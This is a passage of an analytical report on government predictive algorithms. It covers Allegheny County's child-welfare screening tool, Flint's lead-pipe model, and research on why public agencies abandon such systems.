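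The score runs from 1 to 20 and is a rank, so a 20 does not mean a 20 percent chance of removal. Each child in the home gets a score, and the screener sees only the highest. Under the rules the county described in 2024, the next step depends on the score and the children's ages:

- At 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.
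- At 12 or below, with every child aged 7 or older, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice. The default is not to investigate, but staff can do so without special approval.
- In all other cases the screener sees the number, and there is no default.

Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence the child removals later used as labels. Chicago's list lacked this protection. At the end of October 2026, the county's public page still described the tool as in use.

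### What changed after 2016

The county commissioned researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the county began using the tool with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. The study counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. It counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

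By these measures, decisions to investigate became more accurate, though part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children investigated stopped falling. Decisions did not become detectably more consistent among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, but the sample was probably too small to reveal a change. The county changed other rules at the same time, including which families needed a home visit before a decision, so the study measured the combined effect of all the changes. Its test of accuracy was also lenient, because a repeat report can be as unfounded as the original.

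Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a second Stanford evaluation, which looked at about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Staff had become less likely to investigate low-scoring children and much more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. The share of investigated children whose families then received ongoing services fell by 20 percent. The county's other policy changes are a more likely cause than staff choosing cases less well, because the share also fell by 18.4 percent after abuse reports, which the tool does not affect. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates narrowed by 32 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

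The strongest evidence on race comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county began using the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with the highest scores, 18 to 20, it shrank by 6 points, or 65 percent. The county's research summary cites an earlier draft that put that last reduction at 83 percent. The overall gap later widened again, but the reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

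The same study looked for mistakes in both directions. The share of reports that staff set aside and that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for white children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black children. The share that staff investigated without a removal following also fell, from 37.0 to 35.6 percent for white children and from 42.8 to 41.2 percent for Black children. However, these investigations became more common among reports with the highest scores. Whether that increase is harmful depends on whether an investigation that doesn't lead to removal helps the family or only frightens it.

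Two of the study's three authors disclose that they built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. The results suggest that the racial gap narrowed partly because staff investigated more white families with high scores, which someone who wants fewer investigations overall would not consider progress.

A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, randomised access to a tool similar to Allegheny's, which has had no such trial. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports that access to the tool reduced investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because few Black families live in the county. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study found fewer hospital admissions for child injuries when staff could see the score. This is better evidence of safety than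 any from Allegheny, because hospital admissions do not depend on a child-protection agency's decisions.

### Overruling the score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the county screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child in the tool's "high" category, which then meant a score of 15 or more. They found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the screeners and would have been 20 points under the rule.

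In April 2022 county employees told the researchers that the identifier they had used to tell children apart contained errors, and sent them new data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with the new data. The first three rows below give the corrected results. The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows what would have happened if the county had investigated only children who reached the threshold for a default investigation.

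| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Rule: every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Rule: default threshold only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison with the third row is somewhat unfair, because that rule would have investigated 58 percent of all children, more than the screeners did. But even the stricter rule in the last row would have left a wider gap than the screeners' decisions did. With the original data, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better.

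Screeners narrowed the racial gap by weighing the records differently from the model. GroupLens' account of the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that screeners now reduce the bias of a tool the county introduced to reduce theirs.

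Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the exercise is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the score without people. They are right that the fair comparison is with the existing process. The corrected figures show almost no change from that process in the tool's first two years, while their study finds a clear improvement over a longer period. The exercise is still useful because it shows how much the county depends on its screeners' freedom to disagree with the score.

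During the tool's first year, a technical fault showed some screeners wrong scores, which allowed a direct test of that freedom. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones they saw. The test was fairly mild, since the fault affected a small fraction of reports and the wrong scores were usually close to the correct ones. But it suggests that staff who read the family's records themselves can protect against a faulty model.

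Screeners' ability to correct the model depends on their experience and their knowledge of how it works. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool existed. As those colleagues leave, the county could lose some of the judgement that now corrects the model. According to the county's research summary, screeners did not know which data the score used or how the model weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work it out. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

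Staff can also overrule a tool so often that its score hardly matters. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. In an early study in Allegheny, supervisors overruled about a quarter of the default investigations, so the default changed many decisions but did not settle all of them. Overruling works as a safeguard only if the department records the reasons and later checks who was right. In 2024 Allegheny still listed giving screeners feedback on their overrides as a future task.

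### Criticism from the press and the ACLU

An Associated Press investigation in April 2022 brought the Carnegie Mellon findings to a wide audience and raised questions about the tool's reliability and its potential to harden racial disparities. In WHYY's version, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents families in Pittsburgh, complained that many people did not know the county used the tool and argued that families should have a right to everything in their file.

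The county replied that the tool helps social workers do their job and that they can overrule it. Erin Dalton, the director of its human services department, said that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to a report carried by NCJA, an American criminal justice association. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a computer decides, but it doesn't answer Frank, because a supervisor's power to overrule a score gives a family no way to see or dispute it. The harm is smaller than it would be if judges used the score, since removing a child still requires evidence that the family's lawyer can challenge in court, but by then the family has already been investigated.

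A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool resulted in higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*. Disability could affect scores because the first version used records of public mental-health and addiction treatment. Families who pay for private treatment don't appear in those records. The first version also used public-assistance records, which the county removed from the tool in 2018.

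In its 2024 research summary, the county responds to the general charge of racial bias by arguing that the tool reduces disparities. The ACLU compared Black families with white ones, while the county compared the gap before and after the tool was introduced in 2016. Both can be right, because the tool could have narrowed the gap and still left much of it in place. The summary does not discuss disability, and a comparison of racial disparities cannot settle the complaint about it.

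### Los Angeles, Hackney and Oregon

Los Angeles County dropped AURA, a tool developed by a private vendor, after a brief trial. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decision to high error rates and the tool's "black box" nature. They say a private tool in Illinois was dropped for the same reasons.

High error rates are hard to avoid when the outcome is rare, as in the county benefit example. Allegheny has the same problem: only about 9 percent of the neglect investigations in Rittenhouse and colleagues' data led to a removal within three months.

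After abandoning AURA, Los Angeles worked with the team that had designed Allegheny's tool, and by April 2024 Allegheny's research summary listed Los Angeles among the counties using such a tool. The county had therefore rejected AURA specifically rather than predictive tools in general.

Hackney's Early Help Profiling System ran from 2015 to 2019. It was meant to identify families who might need support before anyone called about them. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the systems that a government decided not to pursue. The problems were poor data and profiles that were of little use to staff. Early identification needs better data than call screening does, because a call screener can compare the score with a new report from someone who knows the child.

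Oregon's tool was a state system, but it belongs in the comparison because the state agency there makes the child-protection decision that a county makes in Pennsylvania. The tool was also similar to Allegheny's, and the Associated Press investigation mentioned both. Oregon halted its tool in 2022, soon after the story appeared. Rittenhouse and colleagues say it did so out of concern that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. Allegheny kept using its tool despite the same concern, which published research on that tool supported.

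### Why Allegheny kept its tool

Cheng and colleagues observe that publicly developed tools have proved more resilient than private ones. Allegheny published all the inputs to the first version of its tool, so it could discuss them with critics, which a county using a vendor's black box cannot do. But California abandoned its plans for a predictive tool, partly because of worries about racial equity, even though university researchers had built a trial model there based closely on Allegheny's. Chicago also dropped its police list, which had come from a university.

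Allegheny benefited more visibly from having its own analysts. They spotted the fault in the Carnegie Mellon data, explained it in a video meeting and supplied a corrected set within about a week of first writing to the researchers. The correction did not change the main criticism, but it removed a finding in the tool's favour, that the score was more accurate than the staff. Chicago's police, by contrast, did not have a copy of their algorithm. Allegheny has also been able to change its model, labels and thresholds several times, whereas another government might have had to use a vendor's product unchanged or go without.

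The county could cite published evaluations when it was criticised. They are a less convincing explanation for why it kept the tool, since it continued using it after mixed results in 2019. An outside ethics review had also approved the tool, largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Later evidence only partly supports that judgement.

Continuity of leadership probably mattered at least as much. WITF (2021) reports that Dalton and the previous director, Marc Cherna, developed the tool with the New Zealand team, and calls Dalton its "biggest cheerleader". When the Associated Press story appeared, Dalton was in charge, had spent years on the project and knew the evidence well. That could explain why Allegheny defended its tool when Oregon stopped using its own, though four cases are too few to separate leadership from the other explanations. Outsiders also have reason for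 caution, because leaders who built a tool have an interest in reading mixed results favourably.

Critics argue that the tool's long use is not evidence that it is right. Johnson and colleagues describe overruling as a form of repair that can correct an algorithm's flaws while keeping it in operation. On this view, Allegheny's screeners may have kept the tool in use by correcting its errors. The argument is persuasive, because following every high score would have produced a much larger racial gap and probably a much larger scandal. However, it does not show that the county would do better without the tool, because the screeners' earlier decisions were unequal too.

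Other objections have little to do with accuracy. The county's summary describes seven discussion groups in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about predictive tools. Some wanted the money to go to families instead, and some thought the tools reinforced an agency that punishes parents more than it supports them. The county wrote that the concerns "did not appear justified", which is a fair reply to a factual claim about racial gaps but a poor one to a view about how to spend public money. Nearly eight years after the launch, the county's plans for the tool, listed in the same document, still included evaluating its effect on child safety.

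## Flint's lead pipe model, dropped although it worked

Flint, Michigan, scored homes instead of people, and a household with a high score could get a new water pipe for free. The city stopped using the scores in 2018, and the share of digs that found lead fell sharply. It resumed using them a year later under a legal settlement.

In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials did not treat the water properly, so it corroded the pipes and lead got into the drinking water. Much of the lead came from the service lines, which connect each building to the main under the street. In early 2016 the city set out to replace every service line made of lead or galvanised steel, but it did not know which homes had them.

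### Pipes without records

*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes the records the city eventually found: more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in a basement, and a set of annotated maps. Of 1,489 homes listed as having copper lines, about a quarter turned out to have lines of another material. Jared Webb, one of the researchers, called the maps "only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin" in BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020).

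Mistakes were expensive because a contractor received about $2,500 for digging up a line even if it turned out to be copper, compared with $5,000 for replacing one. Webb estimated that checking every home and replacing lines where necessary would cost $250 million, but the city had about $100 million.

### How the model chose where to dig

Researchers led by Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz began helping the city without charge in the summer of 2016. Their method repeated the same steps as new results came in:

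1. Collect the recorded facts about each of the city's 55,893 parcels of land, including the building's age, value and location, the old pipe records and any water tests.
2. Fit a model to the homes whose pipes someone has already seen. Like Rotterdam's, it used gradient-boosted trees. It gives every other home a probability of having a hazardous line.
3. Adjust the probabilities for each voting precinct. Where crews have checked few homes, the estimate moves towards the city average.
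4. Pick some homes to inspect for what the result would add to the model.
5. Send replacement crews to the homes with the highest probabilities.
6. Enter what the crews find, and fit the model again.

The fourth step was to correct for a biased sample, a problem that also affects welfare and child-protection files. Officials had chosen the first homes because they expected to find lead there, and 165 of the first 171 digs uncovered it. A model fitted only to those homes would have overestimated the lead everywhere else. The researchers persuaded the city to use hydrovac trucks, which loosen soil with a jet of water and vacuum it up. The trucks could expose a pipe for as little as $250, but failed at 20 to 25 percent of sites because they could not dig through pavement. The researchers chose some homes as a representative sample and others because they were of particular interest. They recommended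 a selection rule that favours homes where the model's predictions are uncertain.

A hydrovac check could also save money directly. It costs $250 and avoids a $2,500 dig if the line turns out not to be hazardous. Checking first is therefore cheaper on average than sending the replacement crew straight away, unless the probability that the line is hazardous exceeds 90 percent.

The researchers tested the model on 1,606 homes held back from training. It classified 91.6 percent correctly, caught 97 percent of the hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the safe ones. (One passage of the paper swaps the error rates for hazardous and safe lines, but only this reading fits its other figures.) About 92 percent of the model's flags were right, because roughly 78 percent of the test homes had hazardous lines. Flagging every home would therefore have been about 78 percent accurate. In the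 county benefit example, the same false positive rate would make about nine flags in ten wrong. The test was also somewhat easy, since a test home could be next door to one in the training data. In later work the researchers did not split neighbourhoods between training and test data.

The researchers also simulated how the 2016 and 2017 work would have gone if the city had used their method to choose every home. The share of replacement digs that were unnecessary fell from 18.8 percent to 2 percent, which would save about $11 million over 18,000 replacements. The simulation ignored the time crews spend moving between scattered homes.

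In late 2016 the team greatly overestimated how many lines would need replacing, putting the number between 20,600 and 37,100. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), the city eventually found about 12,980 such lines at 31,930 addresses, or 41 percent.

### A new contractor and a new aim

By the end of 2017 Flint had checked 8,877 homes and replaced 6,256 lines, according to the city's *City Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2018). The city then handed the programme to AECOM, a large engineering firm, under a $5 million contract.

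Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) describes a poor handover. AECOM's contract began on 28 December 2017, so the firm never worked alongside the team it replaced. Its project manager, Alan Wong, said the firm had only a "heat map" of the city from the model. Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address, and that he sent Wong five emails between January and May 2018 and got no answer.

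Mayor Karen Weaver also asked for work in every council ward, and Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had none. Residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and skipped theirs, so Weaver had crews dig at every house on the blocks where they worked. In mid-2018 crews found lead in some lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes, and Weaver switched to full digs. By then the city aimed to dig at every property with an active water account. Skipping some would have meant asking those residents to trust a computer model, and Wong did not think they would.

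The legal settlement that governed the work may have encouraged this approach. Residents and campaign groups had won it in March 2017, and its yearly targets counted excavations: 6,000 by the start of 2018, 12,000 by 2019 and 18,000 by 2020. In December 2018 City of Flint (2018) announced that it had reached 18,313, a year early. The plaintiffs replied in NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents* that the settlement also required the city to target homes likely to have lead, and that more than 80 percent of that year's digs had found copper. (NRDC, the Natural Resources Defense Council, is an environmental group and was one of the plaintiffs.)

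Weaver's wish to check every home was reasonable. Officials had already wrongly assured residents that their water was safe, so a low probability of lead would do little to reassure them. But the city could have checked every home and still started with the homes most likely to have lead pipes, as Schwartz argued in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019).

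### Back to the list

The plaintiffs returned to court in 2018, and the state, which was paying for the work, said it would suspend payments over how the city was running the programme. In February 2019 the city agreed to use the model again. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) recounts the terms adopted that March, which required the city to finish the roughly 4,000 homes on a list produced by the model before digging anywhere else.

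The 2019 results come from *MLive* (2019), in which BlueConduit, the company the researchers founded, summarizes local reporting. The numbers of homes on and off the list are estimates calculated from its totals and percentages. The last column uses a formula from *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020). If the hit rate is *r* and each dig that finds copper costs $3,000, replacing one line costs 5,000 + 3,000(1/*r* − 1) dollars.

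| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines | Hit rate | Cost per line replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | 8,877 | 6,256 | 70% | $6,300 |
| 2018, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | $22,000 |
| 2019, on the list | about 2,100 | about 1,360 | 64% | $6,700 |
| 2019, off the list | about 1,700 | about 50 | 3% | $102,000 |

The cost figures for the first two periods are overestimates because some of those checks used the cheaper hydrovac. The last row shows that the city kept digging at homes unlikely to have lead pipes even after the settlement.

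### How much of the fall was due to dropping the model

Schwartz described a fall from more than 80 percent to 15 percent, but the higher figure excludes hydrovac checks that found copper. A fairer comparison is 70 percent to 15 percent, and dropping the model explains only part of that decline.

Some decline in the hit rate was unavoidable. By the final count, about 6,700 hazardous lines remained at the start of 2018, some of them at vacant properties, so even a perfect list would have had a hit rate of no more than 64 percent over 10,531 digs. The model was also only partly responsible for the high rate before 2018. Officials had found hazardous lines at 33 of the first 36 homes without it, using water tests and the presence of young children or pregnant women. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model had less influence on which homes got replacements than on which got inspections.

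Yet the 2018 digs probably did worse than random digging would have. Of the homes the city checked between January 2018 and October 2020, 20 percent had hazardous lines. Of all properties checked from 2018 to 2026, including vacant ones, 29 percent did. Measured against those rates, the 2018 digs found hazardous lines only about 50 to 75 percent as often as random digging would have.

Many digs found no hazardous line because of where the crews went. Between January and August 2018 they dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found 46 hazardous lines, while in the Fifth Ward they dug at 163 homes and found 156. Old records and the known history of house building pointed to the same areas as the model, so a simple map of house ages might have prevented much of the wasted digging. Nobody tested how much the model would have improved on such a map.

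The 2018 digs provided an unplanned test of the model. Webb and colleagues compared its earlier predictions with the results in each precinct. In the five precincts with the most digs, the model had predicted about 300 hazardous lines at 1,565 homes, and crews found about 130. It had overestimated the number of hazardous lines but was right that these were poor places to look. In the five precincts with the highest predicted rates, crews dug at only 74 homes, and nearly all had hazardous lines. The gap in 2019 between 64 percent for homes on the list and 3 percent for homes off it is further evidence, because both rates come from the same year. At a 64 percent success rate, crews would have needed about 2,450 digs to find the lines that took 10,531 in 2018.

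Most of the avoidable loss in 2018 therefore came from the decision to spread the work across the city. Following the model would have prevented that loss, but other ways of putting homes likely to have lead pipes first might have done so too. Neither the city nor AECOM gave poor predictions as a reason for dropping the model. Ward politics, a bad handover and distrust of computer predictions ended its use, so its abandonment is not evidence that it failed.

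### Why pipes are easier to score than people

A full excavation shows what a pipe is made of, whereas welfare investigations and arrests partly reflect officials' judgement. Extra digging in a neighbourhood can skew the data, but it doesn't put more lead in the ground. Flint could correct that skew with random checks that cost a few hundred dollars and disturbed a patch of soil, while random checks on welfare recipients intrude on people's lives.

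When Flint's model wrongly predicted a lead pipe, the dig wasted a few thousand dollars and left a hole in someone's yard, which contractors sometimes took months or years to repair. If the model missed a lead pipe, the household kept it for longer, which could be serious.

Being flagged in Flint brought a benefit, so the people who felt wronged were those the city had skipped, whereas in Rotterdam and Amsterdam the worry was about the people who had been flagged. A low home value made a Flint household more likely to get a high score. In a fraud model, such an input could direct suspicion at poorer people. In Flint it moved them up the queue for a new pipe, though fairness still mattered because some households had to wait.

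### Every home in the end

By 2020 the city was asking to skip nearly all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods because it believed the houses were too new to have lead. But its records were incomplete, the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of the addresses, and three of eight earlier digs there had found one. The judge ordered the city to do the work and held that the likelihood of finding lead "addresses only the question of priority".

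This ruling limited what the model could save, because a city that has to dig at every home will uncover the same number of copper pipes whatever order it digs in. Most of the forecast $11 million saving then disappears. The model can still help the city replace pipes sooner at the homes most likely to have lead.

CBS News' *Flint's still-unfinished lead pipe replacement* also reports the criticism that going first to the homes likely to have lead pipes kept crews from working through neighbourhoods systematically, and that the city had to check every pipe anyway. Newark, New Jersey, took a lesson from Flint and replaced its lead pipes block by block instead. That makes sense where most homes on a block have lead pipes, but in 2018 Flint's crews had excavated block after block without finding any. Ranking blocks instead of single homes might have kept much of the benefit of both methods,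 since Flint's lead pipes were concentrated in certain areas.

The pandemic, refusals by owners and thousands of vacant homes slowed the rest of the work. Crews checked the last service line at the end of July 2026, more than six years after the settlement's original deadline.

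## What the cases share, and what larger collections show

Of the eight systems in the table, only Allegheny County's has run without a break. Flint dropped its model and later brought it back, and the other six are no longer in use.

| System | Builder | Funder | Comparison with the existing process before full use | Who found fault | Stated reason for ending | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
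| Chicago's list | University team | Federal grants | Pilot of the first version, not randomised | RAND, city Inspector General | RAND's review | Officers' other methods |
| Los Angeles, LASER | Police and a consulting firm | Federal grants | None | Police commission's Inspector General, campaigners | "Inconsistent" data | Officers' judgement |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | University researchers, then their company | Free from the vendor at times | Randomised trial | Police commission's Inspector General, campaigners | Pandemic freeze on contracts | Officers' judgement |
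| Plainfield, PredPol | The same company | City | None | Police, later journalists | Lack of use | Nothing, since officers had ignored it |
| Rotterdam | Accenture, then the city | City | Small pilot, mainly against random selection | City's own tests, Court of Audit | Bias the city could not remove | A planned new model that apparently never ran |
| Amsterdam | City | City | Pilot with a doubtful comparison | City's own tests, welfare recipients' council | Possible discrimination | Caseworkers |
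| Allegheny County | University team | County | None, but evaluations afterwards | Academics, journalists, ACLU | Still in use | Still in use |
| Flint | University researchers | Free from the researchers | Simulation while in use | Nobody found a serious fault | Wish to check every home | Digging across all wards, then the model again |

The governments rarely knew whether a system improved on what they already did. Only Los Angeles ran a randomised comparison before full use, and only for PredPol. The city still abandoned PredPol, while Allegheny has kept a tool that it evaluated only after launch.

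Four of the eight cases began with outside money or free help, and three of those four ended at about the time that arrangement changed. Chicago's grant ran out, Los Angeles apparently faced a new bill for PredPol, and Flint moved its programme from unpaid researchers to a contractor. Funding can't be the whole explanation, because Plainfield, Rotterdam and Amsterdam paid for their own systems and dropped them too.

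The type of builder seems to matter less, since university researchers built both Allegheny's tool and several of those that ended.

Outside reviewers found most of the faults in the big-city police programmes, while both Dutch cities found bias through their own tests. In most cases, staff went back to deciding much as they had before after the tool was dropped. Only Flint has good figures on the replacement, which performed far worse than the model.

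### Reasons for stopping

Eight well-documented cases may not be typical. In 2020, Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, assembled a larger set by asking researchers and campaigners for examples and searching news reports and official documents. They found 61 systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned, some of which belonged to national governments. Thirty-three of the 61 were in North America, 11 in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 10 in the United Kingdom and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and law accounted for 32 of the systems, and welfare and benefits for 12.

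The researchers counted every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
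| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system. Doubts about effectiveness appear in half the cases, more than twice as often as the government's own concerns about privacy or fairness. This fits LASER and Plainfield better than it fits Amsterdam. However, the list mixes motives with pressures. A newspaper investigation, for example, may have led an agency to ask whether its system worked, but it is not itself a reason to stop. The 19 cases of "legal action" include ten legal challenges and nine in which a city council had banned facial recognition or predictive policing.

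The reasons can be mundane, as they were for several British councils. In 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions, the national welfare ministry, encouraged councils to adopt "risk-based verification" for claims for help with rent and local tax. Software from a private supplier rates each claim as low, medium or high risk. Staff check only the essentials of a low-risk claim, such as proof of identity, and give a medium-risk claim the usual checks. A high-risk claim can lead to a credit check or a visit. The suppliers kept their methods confidential, so councils did not know why a claim got its rating.

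Redden and colleagues identified five councils that stopped:

- North Tyneside stopped in 2019. The software had often rated low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed payments, and staff usually could not find out why.
- Bristol used the software from October 2014 to September 2020. It found very few fraudulent claims and did not save the staff time the council had expected.
- Harrow stopped in 2020, mainly because a new national benefit, Universal Credit, was taking over many of the simpler claims.
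- Two councils that the researchers did not name stopped in 2019 and 2020. One said the software had made no material difference, and the other found it expensive and needed to save money.

Developers also give practical reasons when researchers ask them. Chappidi and Singh reviewed about 160 academic and other publications and sorted the causes of abandonment into six groups. They then looked for these causes in 91 abandoned systems from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI. They did the same with an anonymous survey in which people who work on AI systems described 12 that their organisations had abandoned.

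| Group of causes | Examples | Incident database (of 91) | Survey (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Public backlash, expert criticism | 45 to 48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection, liability | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Unsuitable data, poor performance | 23 to 26 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior backer | 3 to 10 | 8 |
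| Resource constraints | Cost, lack of expertise | 4 | 6 |

(The paper's text and its summary table give different totals for four of the groups, hence the ranges. The survey column is counted from the paper's list of cases and leaves out five systems that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not.)

The causes rank in nearly opposite orders in the two sets. Ethical concerns contributed to ending 89 percent of the cases in the database but a quarter of those in the survey. Much of the difference must come from how the cases were collected, since a database of controversies will contain few systems that failed quietly for lack of data. Developers deal with budgets and faulty data every day and may be slower to report an ethical fault in their own work. Timing also contributes to the difference, because 85 percent of the database cases ended after deployment,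 while most of the surveyed cases ended before it.

The survey is too small to settle the question. Chappidi and Singh recruited respondents through professional networks, and few of the 12 systems clearly belonged to a government. One that apparently did was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. Still, the British councils' reasons resemble those in the survey more than those in the database, which suggests that cost and poor performance end more public systems than one would expect from the news coverage.

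### From discovery to shutdown

Johnson and colleagues studied how such endings unfold. They reconstructed the history of 40 algorithms that critics wanted stopped, 24 of which somebody had abandoned by the time of the study. The set includes consumer products, such as a tool that cropped pictures on Twitter, as well as government systems. The researchers divide the process into six phases:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that the system exists or that it does harm.
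2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence about how it works.
3. **Dissemination:** they take their concerns to a wider audience.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation in charge responds, or refuses to.
5. **Decision:** somebody with authority repairs the system, leaves it alone or ends it.
6. **Death:** the organisation moves to another process and deals, or fails to deal, with past harm.

Pittsburgh went through most of these. In February 2017 the city began a crime-forecasting pilot with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University without telling the public. People found out in October 2018, when the researchers published an evaluation. Students at the university filed records requests, and in June 2020 they held online teach-ins and started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot had ended, and the council banned predictive policing in September. The process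 took 43 months, and for the first 20 hardly anyone outside the project could have objected.

By contrast, an American eating-disorder charity announced that it would shut down its chatbot two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations generally abandoned consumer products faster than systems they use to make decisions about other people. A chatbot's users can read its bad advice, but residents of Pittsburgh could not see which streets the software had picked.

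The phases can repeat, and some cases skip several. They fit Chicago and Los Angeles fairly well but Plainfield badly, because the police there lost interest in PredPol without any campaign. Amsterdam also departs from them, because the city itself presented its plan to the group that became its first critic.

In most of the 24 cases, the organisation that built or used the system chose to stop. Few organisations explained why publicly, and those that did often cited harm. However, organisations could be under considerable pressure when they made this choice. Oregon halted its child-protection tool, which had been in progress for four years, two weeks after the Associated Press story. During those two weeks, a US senator had asked the agency about racial bias.

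The decision took much longer, often several years, when a court or an executive agency forced it. In Idaho, an algorithm had set care budgets for disabled people, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement. The delay is partly because litigation is slow. But a dispute is also more likely to reach court when officials refuse to back down, so the court cases would probably have been among the slowest anyway.

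Redden and colleagues' figures suggest that governments abandon systems less voluntarily than the word "chose" implies. Eighteen of their 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use. Of the other 43 systems, 3 ended during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after deployment. A government review or legal challenge ended 18 of those 31. Consumer products probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, since a company can withdraw a chatbot without changing how it makes other decisions.

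The German state of Baden-Württemberg is one of the few deployers that stopped after a proper test. Its police tried burglary-forecasting software in two cities from 2015 to 2019 and had an outside research institute evaluate it. The institute found that the software was more useful in some areas than others and that its effect on burglaries was disappointing. The larger collections don't include a count of deployers that ran such a test, so they can't be used to confirm that going without one is as common as the eight cases suggest.

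### After a system ends

Ending a system rarely undoes the decisions made with it. In most cases where the system had already been in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation reviewed past results. As far as they could tell, Oregon did not reopen closed child-protection investigations. The Idaho settlement was an exception because it guaranteed people their original budgets.

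A system is also harder to stop once other work depends on it. After an Arkansas court ruled against the algorithm that set home-care hours, officials had to quickly create a new process and train people to do assessments. A police department that stops printing maps of predicted crime does not have this problem, which may be one reason the police tools in the table ended without much disruption.

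Some organisations later bring back an abandoned system or replace it with another of the same kind. Chappidi and Singh excluded some cases from their study because the organisation had brought the system back, and many of their survey respondents expected to try again with more time or staff. Spokane, Washington, spent nearly three years on its own tool for scoring defendants before trial, but staff turnover, software faults and trouble matching the state's court data kept it from working as intended. The city and county then switched to the Public Safety Assessment. A count of abandoned systems would include Spokane's tool, even though its courts did not abandon risk scores.

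### Pressure to adopt

The reasons for adopting these systems help explain why so many ended over money or results. Redden and colleagues write that agencies facing cuts to their services turn to them to save money and target resources. An agency that buys software to save staff time has a clear reason to drop it when the savings do not appear, as happened in Bristol.

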